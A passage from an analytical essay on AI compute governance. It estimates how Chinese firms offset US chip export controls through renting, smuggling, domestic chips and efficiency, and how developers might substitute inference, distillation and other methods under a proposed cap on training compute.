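Renting was the easiest response because it was legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the legality of renting to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. But from November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a license to receive the chips themselves, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore use a restricted chip in Malaysia if someone else owned it.

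In November 2025, journalists reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported that such training had grown steadily since the H20 restriction that April, which is some evidence that the controls caused it. Another report that month said INF Tech, a Shanghai company, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan. ChinaTalk counts a Blackwell chip of this type as about 2.5 H100s, so INF Tech's chips would be equivalent to nearly 6,000 H100s and Tencent's to 37,500.

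Known deals like these make up a small part of ChinaTalk's estimate of one million, which also includes an allowance for undiscovered deals. Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* mainly concludes that the amount is unknown, with a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using much of this for large training runs, although ChinaTalk expects it to. Training needs fast connections between the chips, not between the chips and the engineers, and Alibaba and ByteDance apparently managed it. Chinese legal restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a more likely obstacle, as a reader of the article suggested.

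A rented chip is as good as a purchased one while the rental lasts, but the United States can still cut off supplies to the chip's owner. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was studying these rentals after a strong new Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to them. BIS restricted the rentals three months later.

Suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

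Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so it is too early to know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose or where they will look next. They could turn to the United States, where Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers and use them from abroad. American officials could monitor those data centers more easily than ones in Malaysia.

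### How many chips smugglers have brought in

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has the most careful published estimate of chip smuggling. It puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first adds up the chips that left legitimate supply chains according to indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median was about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each seems to sell, and its median was about 700,000.

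The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling gets detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its figure is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 largely because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both build on an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

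Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries keep records.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a larger figure, saying that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 and the equipment around it need very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, that is about 1.1 million H100s. The number of H100 equivalents is higher if many of the chips are newer. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this claim and has published only part of it.

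The H20 restriction shows how hard it is to calculate a displacement rate from such figures. China had been buying H20s worth roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. In the three months after the United States restricted them, the Financial Times found that smugglers sold over $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a displacement rate, L, close to 100%, but Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling had already averaged about 40,000 a quarter in 2024, when H20s were legal. The restriction may have added much less than 44,000 to smuggling, or far more chips may have been smuggled that quarter than journalists could find.

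Buyers of smuggled chips may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia won't service the chips if they fail.

### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, expects $12 billion of revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, but it is still far behind Nvidia in the total computing power of the chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts Huawei's total at about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, even assuming Huawei makes two million chips, and projects 2% in 2027.

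The main constraint on Chinese AI chip production in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep an AI chip busy. Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had to rely on those factories alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The United States also restricts the machines that China would need to make denser chips. In the simple market formula, these equipment controls keep the supply elasticity of Chinese producers low, so the producers replace less of the lost imports.

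Some chip production counted as domestic still depended on imports, which had shifted from finished chips to components. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, and Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large amounts of both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so extrapolating from Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 would probably overestimate its growth over the next few years.

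It is also unclear how much of Huawei's growth the American controls caused. The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the United States had allowed them again. Some companies may therefore have bought from Huawei because of Chinese policy rather than American rules.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient

Chinese companies can also try to get more out of each chip. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American ones on many tests. DeepSeek reported that the final training run used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of broadly similar ability.

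Some people concluded that the controls had backfired. When an input becomes scarce, engineers have more reason to learn to do without it, and DeepSeek's published methods partly fit this account. Nvidia had given the H800 slow connections to satisfy the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's engineers helped make up for this by programming part of each chip to manage communication, which a company with H100s would have had less reason to do.

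Skeptics reply that developers everywhere learn to train equally good models with less computing power each year. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly fit that trend. The skeptics also point out that DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and that DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023. The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, which also needed chips. Finally, if two companies have equally efficient methods, the one with more chips can train a better model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

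The first two objections concern whether the controls displaced anything. If DeepSeek would have found the same methods without export controls, its efficiency is not displacement, even if it weakens the controls. The objection about scale could be right whether or not the controls displaced anything.

To separate the explanations, researchers could compare how quickly Chinese and American developers reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance, before and after October 2022. If scarcity caused the gains, the Chinese developers should have sped up relative to the Americans. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can copy them, and Chinese companies can copy published American methods. Gains caused by scarcity could therefore speed up both groups, and a difference-in-differences estimate could be near zero even if scarcity had mattered a great deal.

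The type of improvement is better evidence of the controls' effect. Workarounds for slow connections between chips suggest that the controls prompted them, while anyone could have developed a method that saves just as much on an H100. Researchers could also look at what happens when access changes. If scarcity drives efficiency, developers that depended on rented chips should improve their efficiency faster after November 2026 than those that didn't. If scarcity mostly limits scale, they should release smaller or later models.

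The evidence so far best supports a modest version of the first view, in which chip scarcity influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on but probably explains only part of their success. Most of this evidence comes from the company's own technical reports and from statements by people with a stake in the policy, including Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and favors the controls.

### Why there is no overall displacement rate

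To calculate L, we would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought legally without the controls. ChinaTalk's figures don't include this, and no other credible estimate seems to exist. If the controls caused all of the smuggling, half of the renting and a third of domestic production, displaced computing power would be about 1.27 million H100-equivalents. L would then be 36% if Chinese companies would have bought 4 million legally without the controls instead of 460,000, or 82% if they would have bought 2 million.

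Both purchase figures and the shares are guesses. The estimates of smuggling and renting are so uncertain that the answer could easily fall outside this range. Even a correct L would leave out efficiency gains, which let a developer reach the same capability without additional chips.

### How much capability came back

China's share of the world's AI computing power is still small. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there. It also estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

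The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than these shares might suggest. Epoch AI found that from 2023, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on its capabilities index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference in performance at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Such a percentage depends on the test, because any gap looks small on a test that both countries' models have nearly mastered, and even a small gap in scores can take months to close.

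In early results, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, ranked third on one independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already argued that China has enough computing power for frontier AI because developers can combine many weaker chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds that adding up computing power ignores large differences in what chips can do. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. Kimi K3's success is poor evidence that Chinese developers can manage with domestic chips, because the model drew officials' attention to rented Nvidia chips.

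We can't attribute the seven-month gap to the controls either. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the controls took effect, so we have no earlier gap to compare. Chinese developers also have less money, which could contribute to the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The kinds of displacement differ in how much capability they restore. Renting gave Chinese developers the same chips as their American rivals, but only while the US government allowed it. Smuggling provides good chips, but at a higher price and without support. American licensing can't restrict Chinese chips once China can make every part, but those chips are slower and China makes too few of them. More efficient methods restore capability without extra chips. Because American companies can use them too, these methods do more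 to help China reach a given capability sooner than to help it catch up with the leader.

A delay of several months could therefore be valuable to a government that wants to stay ahead in a military competition, but it is much less useful if the aim is to prevent a dangerous capability from existing in China at all.

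## What can substitute for a larger AI training run

A company under a training-run cap would still have its chips, unlike a company that can't buy advanced chips and has to find computing power elsewhere. The capped company could use its chips for anything except a run above the cap, so it would probably look for other ways to make a smaller model more capable. How much these methods would weaken the cap depends on what the cap counts as training and how closely each method can match the results of a larger run.

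### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that prohibit

The main compute thresholds in law so far trigger duties but don't prohibit anything. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists the developer's resulting duties: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Lighter duties generally begin at 10^23 FLOP, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

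According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), these duties apply from August 2025 and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission has since been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The threshold may change. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

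In the United States, a Biden administration order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration rescinded it. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses the same threshold and a revenue test to decide which developers must meet its transparency requirements.

A developer is allowed to cross any of these thresholds if it does some extra work, much as American banks grew past $50 billion in assets when the cost of the stricter rules was modest. If few developers try to stay below 10^25 or 10^26, we can infer very little from that about what they would do under a prohibition.

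The most detailed proposal for a prohibition comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. (*Building the Pause Button*, the subtitle of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), describes a similar idea.) The MIRI agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has these rules:

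| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring by inspectors |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

Post-training is any further training of a model after its main run. The separate limit on it mainly targets models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments cannot recall the published copies, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

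Scher and colleagues deliberately set their cap of 10^24 FLOP below the frontier (DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3×10^24 FLOP). They want a margin because future models trained with that much compute will be more capable than today's. They left inference unrestricted because controlling it would require more invasive measures.

### More inference compute

A language model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation. The model can use more inference compute by generating a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it correct mistakes and try other approaches. A developer can also run the model on the same problem many times and select the best attempt. Both methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they don't add to training compute.

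OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, showed how much this could achieve. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* points out that DeepSeek-R1 then matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training, well below the EU threshold.

To judge how far inference could weaken a cap, we need to know how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated this from public test results. The work was part of a MIRI fellowship, and one of the agreement's authors mentored it. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and compared how many tokens each group needed to reach the same score. Reaching the same score with one order of magnitude less training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude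 more inference compute, by this estimate.

The figures behind this estimate give a lower number, about 1.2 orders of magnitude. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, 14 times as many as the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

A smaller model also uses less compute per token, so the increase in tokens overstates the increase in compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that for models of the most efficient size, compute per token grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then use about a third as much compute per token, so fourteen times the tokens would take only about 4.6 times the compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Real models often aren't the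 most efficient size, so this correction is rough, but it suggests that substituting inference for training may take less compute than the headline figure implies.

Earlier estimates are similar. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, and Pistillo and Villalobos both take their figures from a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote, so the figures are not independent of each other.

| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training compute saved | Orders of inference per order of training |
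| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times | 1 to 2.1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 2 to 3 orders | about 2 orders | 1 to 1.5 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 5 to 6 orders | 3 to 4 orders | about 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as published | 1.4 orders | 1 order | 1.4 |
| Ruiloba Portilla's tokens | 1.2 orders | 1 order | 1.2 |
| The same, adjusted for model size | 0.7 orders | 1 order | 0.7 |

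All of these numbers are imprecise. Ruiloba Portilla compares different models, and if the smaller ones are newer, some of the apparent effect of inference comes from better training methods. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so many of the models may be in the wrong group.

The exchange of extra inference for training has a limit, which matters as much as the rate. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off after a certain number of tokens for models released in every half-year studied. Pistillo and Villalobos put the limit for most tasks at two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference. By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 and then stop improving. In mathematics and programming, it might match one trained with 10^27 or 10^28, because a computer can often check the answers, so it is worth generating thousands and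 keeping one that works. Ord's example, in which 10,000 times more inference lifts a 10^24 model to the level of a 10^27 model, therefore seems realistic for those subjects but too optimistic for most others.

Newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores stop rising. Ruiloba Portilla also looked only at single runs of each test, so the results don't include any gains from repeated attempts.

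Inference seems to be a weaker substitute for training compute on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one of which had nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. This suggests the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference substitutes best on harder, longer tasks, because a small model that gains little from extra tokens can't use them to catch up. However, two models from one company are limited evidence.

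### Who could afford the extra inference

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer. Suppose an answer from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP costs one cent. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 630 times as much inference to match it, which would raise the cost of an answer to very roughly $6.30. A company that serves a billion answers a day can't afford that, but someone who needs only a thousand answers would pay about $6,300 in total.

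A cap would therefore restrict ordinary commercial use more than rare, valuable tasks. Ord makes the same point about misuse, because somebody looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon needs very good performance on only a few questions. For such misuse, k, the harm from a displaced unit relative to a removed one, may be close to 1. It should be lower for dangers that require a lot of AI work at once, such as sudden mass unemployment, because if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

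Caparelli Piochi warns that an AI agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task, and that total inference can far exceed the model's training compute. That can be true of all users' inference combined, but a single task uses very little by comparison. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 7×10^10 operations per token, so a task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take about 4×10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of what the model's training took. There is therefore room to use far more compute on one important task.

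Inference compute is also growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, though it expects the pace to slow. At an exchange rate of 1.4, if models used all of that growth to think longer about the same tasks, it would be worth about as much as tripling training compute, provided the models had not yet reached their limits.

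### Post-training and synthetic data

Post-training can improve a model a lot with little compute. One form that is now common is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute on reinforcement learning. Using more compute for it does not always produce a better model. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for its main training run, without a clear improvement in performance.

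Whether post-training helps a developer avoid a threshold depends on what the rule counts. The EU counts it toward the same 10^25 total if the developer does it before release. When another company modifies a finished model, EU guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Pistillo and Villalobos would set that line at 15%. They calculate that about 14% more training is enough to detectably improve a model's general ability to predict text.

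By that standard, MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is strict, since it is 0.1% of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP model. But the 14% figure is for more training of the same kind, and some methods need far less. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. The limit would prevent large-scale retraining of old models but probably not every useful improvement.

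Developers can also use inference to improve training. In the simpler of two ways Ord describes, a model uses a lot of inference compute to produce synthetic data, such as mathematical proofs or computer programs. The developer tests them, keeps the best and trains the next model on them. This helps if good text written by people is running out. Under a cap on training compute, a developer could still improve the data its next model learns from.

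The other way is a repeated loop. A developer uses extra inference to improve a model's performance, trains a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra inference, and then does the same with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves to play better than its neural network could alone, and then trained on the results. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the final version's rating was 3,055. Training had given the network much of the benefit of search, but the program still needed the extra inference to play far beyond human level.

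Ord doubts that this will work equally well for language models, because it is much harder to tell whether an essay or a business plan has improved than to tell who won a game of Go. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any developer succeed with the full loop. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether developers are using it, but finds that the conditions for it are improving. Developers are building smaller models for a given amount of training, which makes them cheaper to run, and the price of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests has been falling by a median factor of 73 per year.

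If the loop works, the exchange rates above become much less informative, because the developer runs the extra inference once and every later answer benefits. The EU's definition of training compute includes compute used to generate synthetic data. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which seems to leave out data generated beforehand by another model. However, inspectors under the draft would review the data and methods of any run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse to approve it.

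### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student learns faster than it would from ordinary text, because those outputs reflect patterns the teacher has already learned.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can cut training compute by up to ten times, which is a generous reading of their evidence. Some of it shows only that distilled models were up to ten times smaller than the models they learned from, not that they were as capable. In the experiment they cite that compared performance directly, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. All of these studies predate reasoning models. Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss enlarging a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch,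 which saved 20 to 76%.

Distillation differs from the other substitutes because it needs a teacher model. Under a worldwide cap that everyone obeyed, nobody could train a new teacher above the limit, so distillation would mostly spread capabilities that already existed. Under a national cap, a developer could learn from stronger models abroad. If a threshold applied only to models on the market, a company could train a large model, never release it, and sell only the student. The student would look like an unusually efficient small model, even though training both models took more compute than training the large one alone.

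### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would allow the capabilities of a 10^25 model after about two years and those of a 10^26 model after about four.

Most of this progress would presumably happen even without a cap, so it would not count as displacement. But anyone trying to prevent a dangerous capability has to plan for all the progress.

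More recent data mostly measure the cost of running a model. Ruiloba Portilla, for example, reports a 73-fold annual fall in that cost, which reflects cheaper chips and smaller models as well as better algorithms. We can't use this figure to work out how quickly training is becoming more efficient.

Progress also may not continue at the same rate under a cap, because some improvements help only in large models. An earlier estimate put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main innovations in small models and found that they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from published research still left the total under 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage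 over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute.

A cap would remove the benefit of any future method that works only above 10^24 FLOP, but it would do less to stop researchers from discovering new methods. The larger model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2×10^19 FLOP to train, several hundred times less than the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Developers now test promising methods in larger and larger runs because small experiments can mislead, but under a cap nobody would need to know whether a method worked at 10^26 FLOP.

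Scher and colleagues accept that a cap on training runs would not stay effective for long by itself. They also want to prohibit research on more efficient training, partly because progress in efficiency is uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of normal progress, and another such advance could come with little warning.

### Training spread over many sites

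A developer can also divide one training run among several data centers. Each site works on part of the job, and the sites regularly exchange their changes to the model's parameters. These exchanges are slow over long distances, so developers need special techniques to keep the sites synchronized.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training one model across several data centers could make compute thresholds unworkable, because a regulator who watches individual data centers may not notice that they are working together. Companies have a strong reason to develop the technique even without regulation, since few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. The article describes its most extreme scenario, training models on huge numbers of home computers, as unlikely.

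Spreading out a run doesn't reduce the compute it uses, so a divided run that exceeds a cap on total compute is still illegal. Dividing it only makes the violation harder to detect. If the cap applies to each data center separately, dividing the run is a legal way to avoid it. MIRI's draft limits the total and would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

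### What training compute still limits

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the substitutes help large models too. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference. Ord expects the most capable models to remain those that use a lot of compute, so he still thinks thresholds are useful. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, but know of no better measure available before a model exists. They add that developers have usually used efficiency gains to build more capable models, not to save compute.

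This is a good defense of the EU's threshold, which is meant to identify the most advanced models so that regulators can examine them. For that purpose it doesn't matter if every model improves, as long as the ones with the most training compute stay ahead.

The capability gap between a capped model and a larger one gives only limited support for a cap, because a cap is supposed to keep capability below a dangerous level. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could reach that level and still be far less capable than one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Nobody knows where the level is. Scher and colleagues describe their proposed thresholds as guesses, and their agreement would let its technical body change them as methods improve, unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

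## How to forecast the displacement from a cap on training runs

Nobody has yet enforced a cap on the size of AI training runs, so a forecaster has to combine evidence from other rules with estimates of how developers could replace training compute. The resulting range will be wide, but it can still show which assumptions matter most.

### The procedure

A forecast should start with the government's goal, because the same response to a cap can count as success or failure. If a cap stops nine of ten planned runs and the tenth goes ahead in another country, a government that wants fewer dangerous models has achieved 90% of its aim, while one that wants no such model to exist has gained a delay at best.

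Next, list every margin before looking at data. Then look for the closest evidence on each margin. The best match is a case where people had similar options, even if the industry was very different:

| Margin | Closest cases | What they suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | French firms, Japanese cars, American banks | Many runs just under the cap, and some false reporting |
| Method | OxyContin users, DeepSeek | A quick switch to whatever substitute already exists |
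| Place | British bank loans, AI chips rented abroad | Large shifts where outsiders already do the same business |
| Actor | Sister firms in China's carbon markets | Fast movement between companies with one owner |
| Time | Methamphetamine precursors | A strong early effect that may fade within months |

A forecast should use a low and a high value for each response instead of an average across fields. The displacement rate was 33% for British bank loans and about −38% for coca near sprayed municipalities, so an average would be close to zero, which is far from both.

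The next step is to check that the forecast doesn't count any compute or capability gain twice. A chip that is answering customers' questions can't also run experiments, so a developer can't move all its research compute to inference and keep up its research. A forecaster may also count the same gain twice by adding a separate allowance for inference to an estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes such an estimate by placing 179 models on one scale of capability, but some of those models reason at length before they answer, so part of the measured gain may come from extra inference.

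Finally, write down what would prove the forecast wrong, and by when.

### Illustration: a cap of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP takes effect when leading developers would otherwise have used 10^26, a tenfold reduction in training compute. The figures that follow illustrate the method and are not predictions of any actual law's effect.

At an exchange rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, a developer needs about 16 times as much inference to make up for losing one order of magnitude of training compute. At 1.4 it needs 25 times as much, and at 0.7, the rate after a rough correction for model size, it needs five times as much. A user with a few very valuable tasks can afford any of these increases, and a gap of one order of magnitude is within the range where extra inference still helps on most tasks. For that user, the displacement rate,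 L, is therefore close to 100% from the first day.

Ordinary customers would recover less, because developers don't have enough chips to give them all 25 times as much compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a developer might divide its compute, with 64% for improving its models through research and training and 19% for serving customers. If that developer moved half of the 64% to customers, the customers' share would rise to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. At an exchange rate of 1.4, that makes up 0.31 of the missing order of magnitude, so L is 31%.

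That percentage depends on the unit. Recovering 0.31 orders of magnitude makes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP, a gain of only 11% of the missing operations. Orders of magnitude are the better unit because capability tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

### How long better algorithms take to make up the rest

Better training methods would gradually close the remaining gap. That improvement determines how long the cap delays a given capability, though most of the improvement isn't displacement.

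If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the usual estimate, it makes up for a tenfold reduction in training compute in 2.1 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, which shortens this to 1.8 years. Ho and colleagues also found faster gains than earlier researchers had, though the results were broadly consistent.

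The current rate may be faster still. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate covers AI progress in general, but if algorithms alone improved twice as fast, they would improve ninefold a year and regain the order of magnitude in about one year.

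A cap could also slow research. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute in the experiments that introduced each of 36 innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight H100 chips. The compute used in such experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, still a tenth of the cap in this illustration.

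Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. But researchers with less compute would presumably waste less of it. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a cap, so the conclusion that caps alone probably won't slow research dramatically is inconvenient for the institute.

New methods may also help less under a cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude, to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They put the gains for small models at no more than 100-fold from 2012 to 2023, or tenfold every five and a half years.

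That is probably too pessimistic for a 10^25 cap, since the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a very large model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps growing, so capabilities eventually stop improving under a fixed compute limit.

The delay is the time until ordinary customers get what a 10^26 run would have given them at the start:

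| Yearly gain from algorithms | Delay with no extra inference | Delay with 2.7 times the inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.5 years | 3.8 years |

The last column uses an exchange rate of 1.4. With threefold progress, lowering the rate to 1.2 shortens the delay from 1.5 years to 1.3, and lowering it to 0.7 shortens the delay to 0.8. The speed of algorithmic progress affects the delay much more than the exchange rate does, because the delay varies by three years across the plausible speeds.

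These figures leave out growth in the number of chips. The world's capacity for AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold a year. If a developer's inference capacity grew that fast, and all the growth went into longer reasoning on the same tasks, the 1.5 years would fall to about nine months.

Developers without a cap would also keep scaling. In 2025, Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggested that leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years. At that pace, an uncapped developer would use about ten times its starting compute after a year and a half. By then, the capped developers would have reached the level they originally missed, but they would still be behind the uncapped ones.

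### How much international coverage changes

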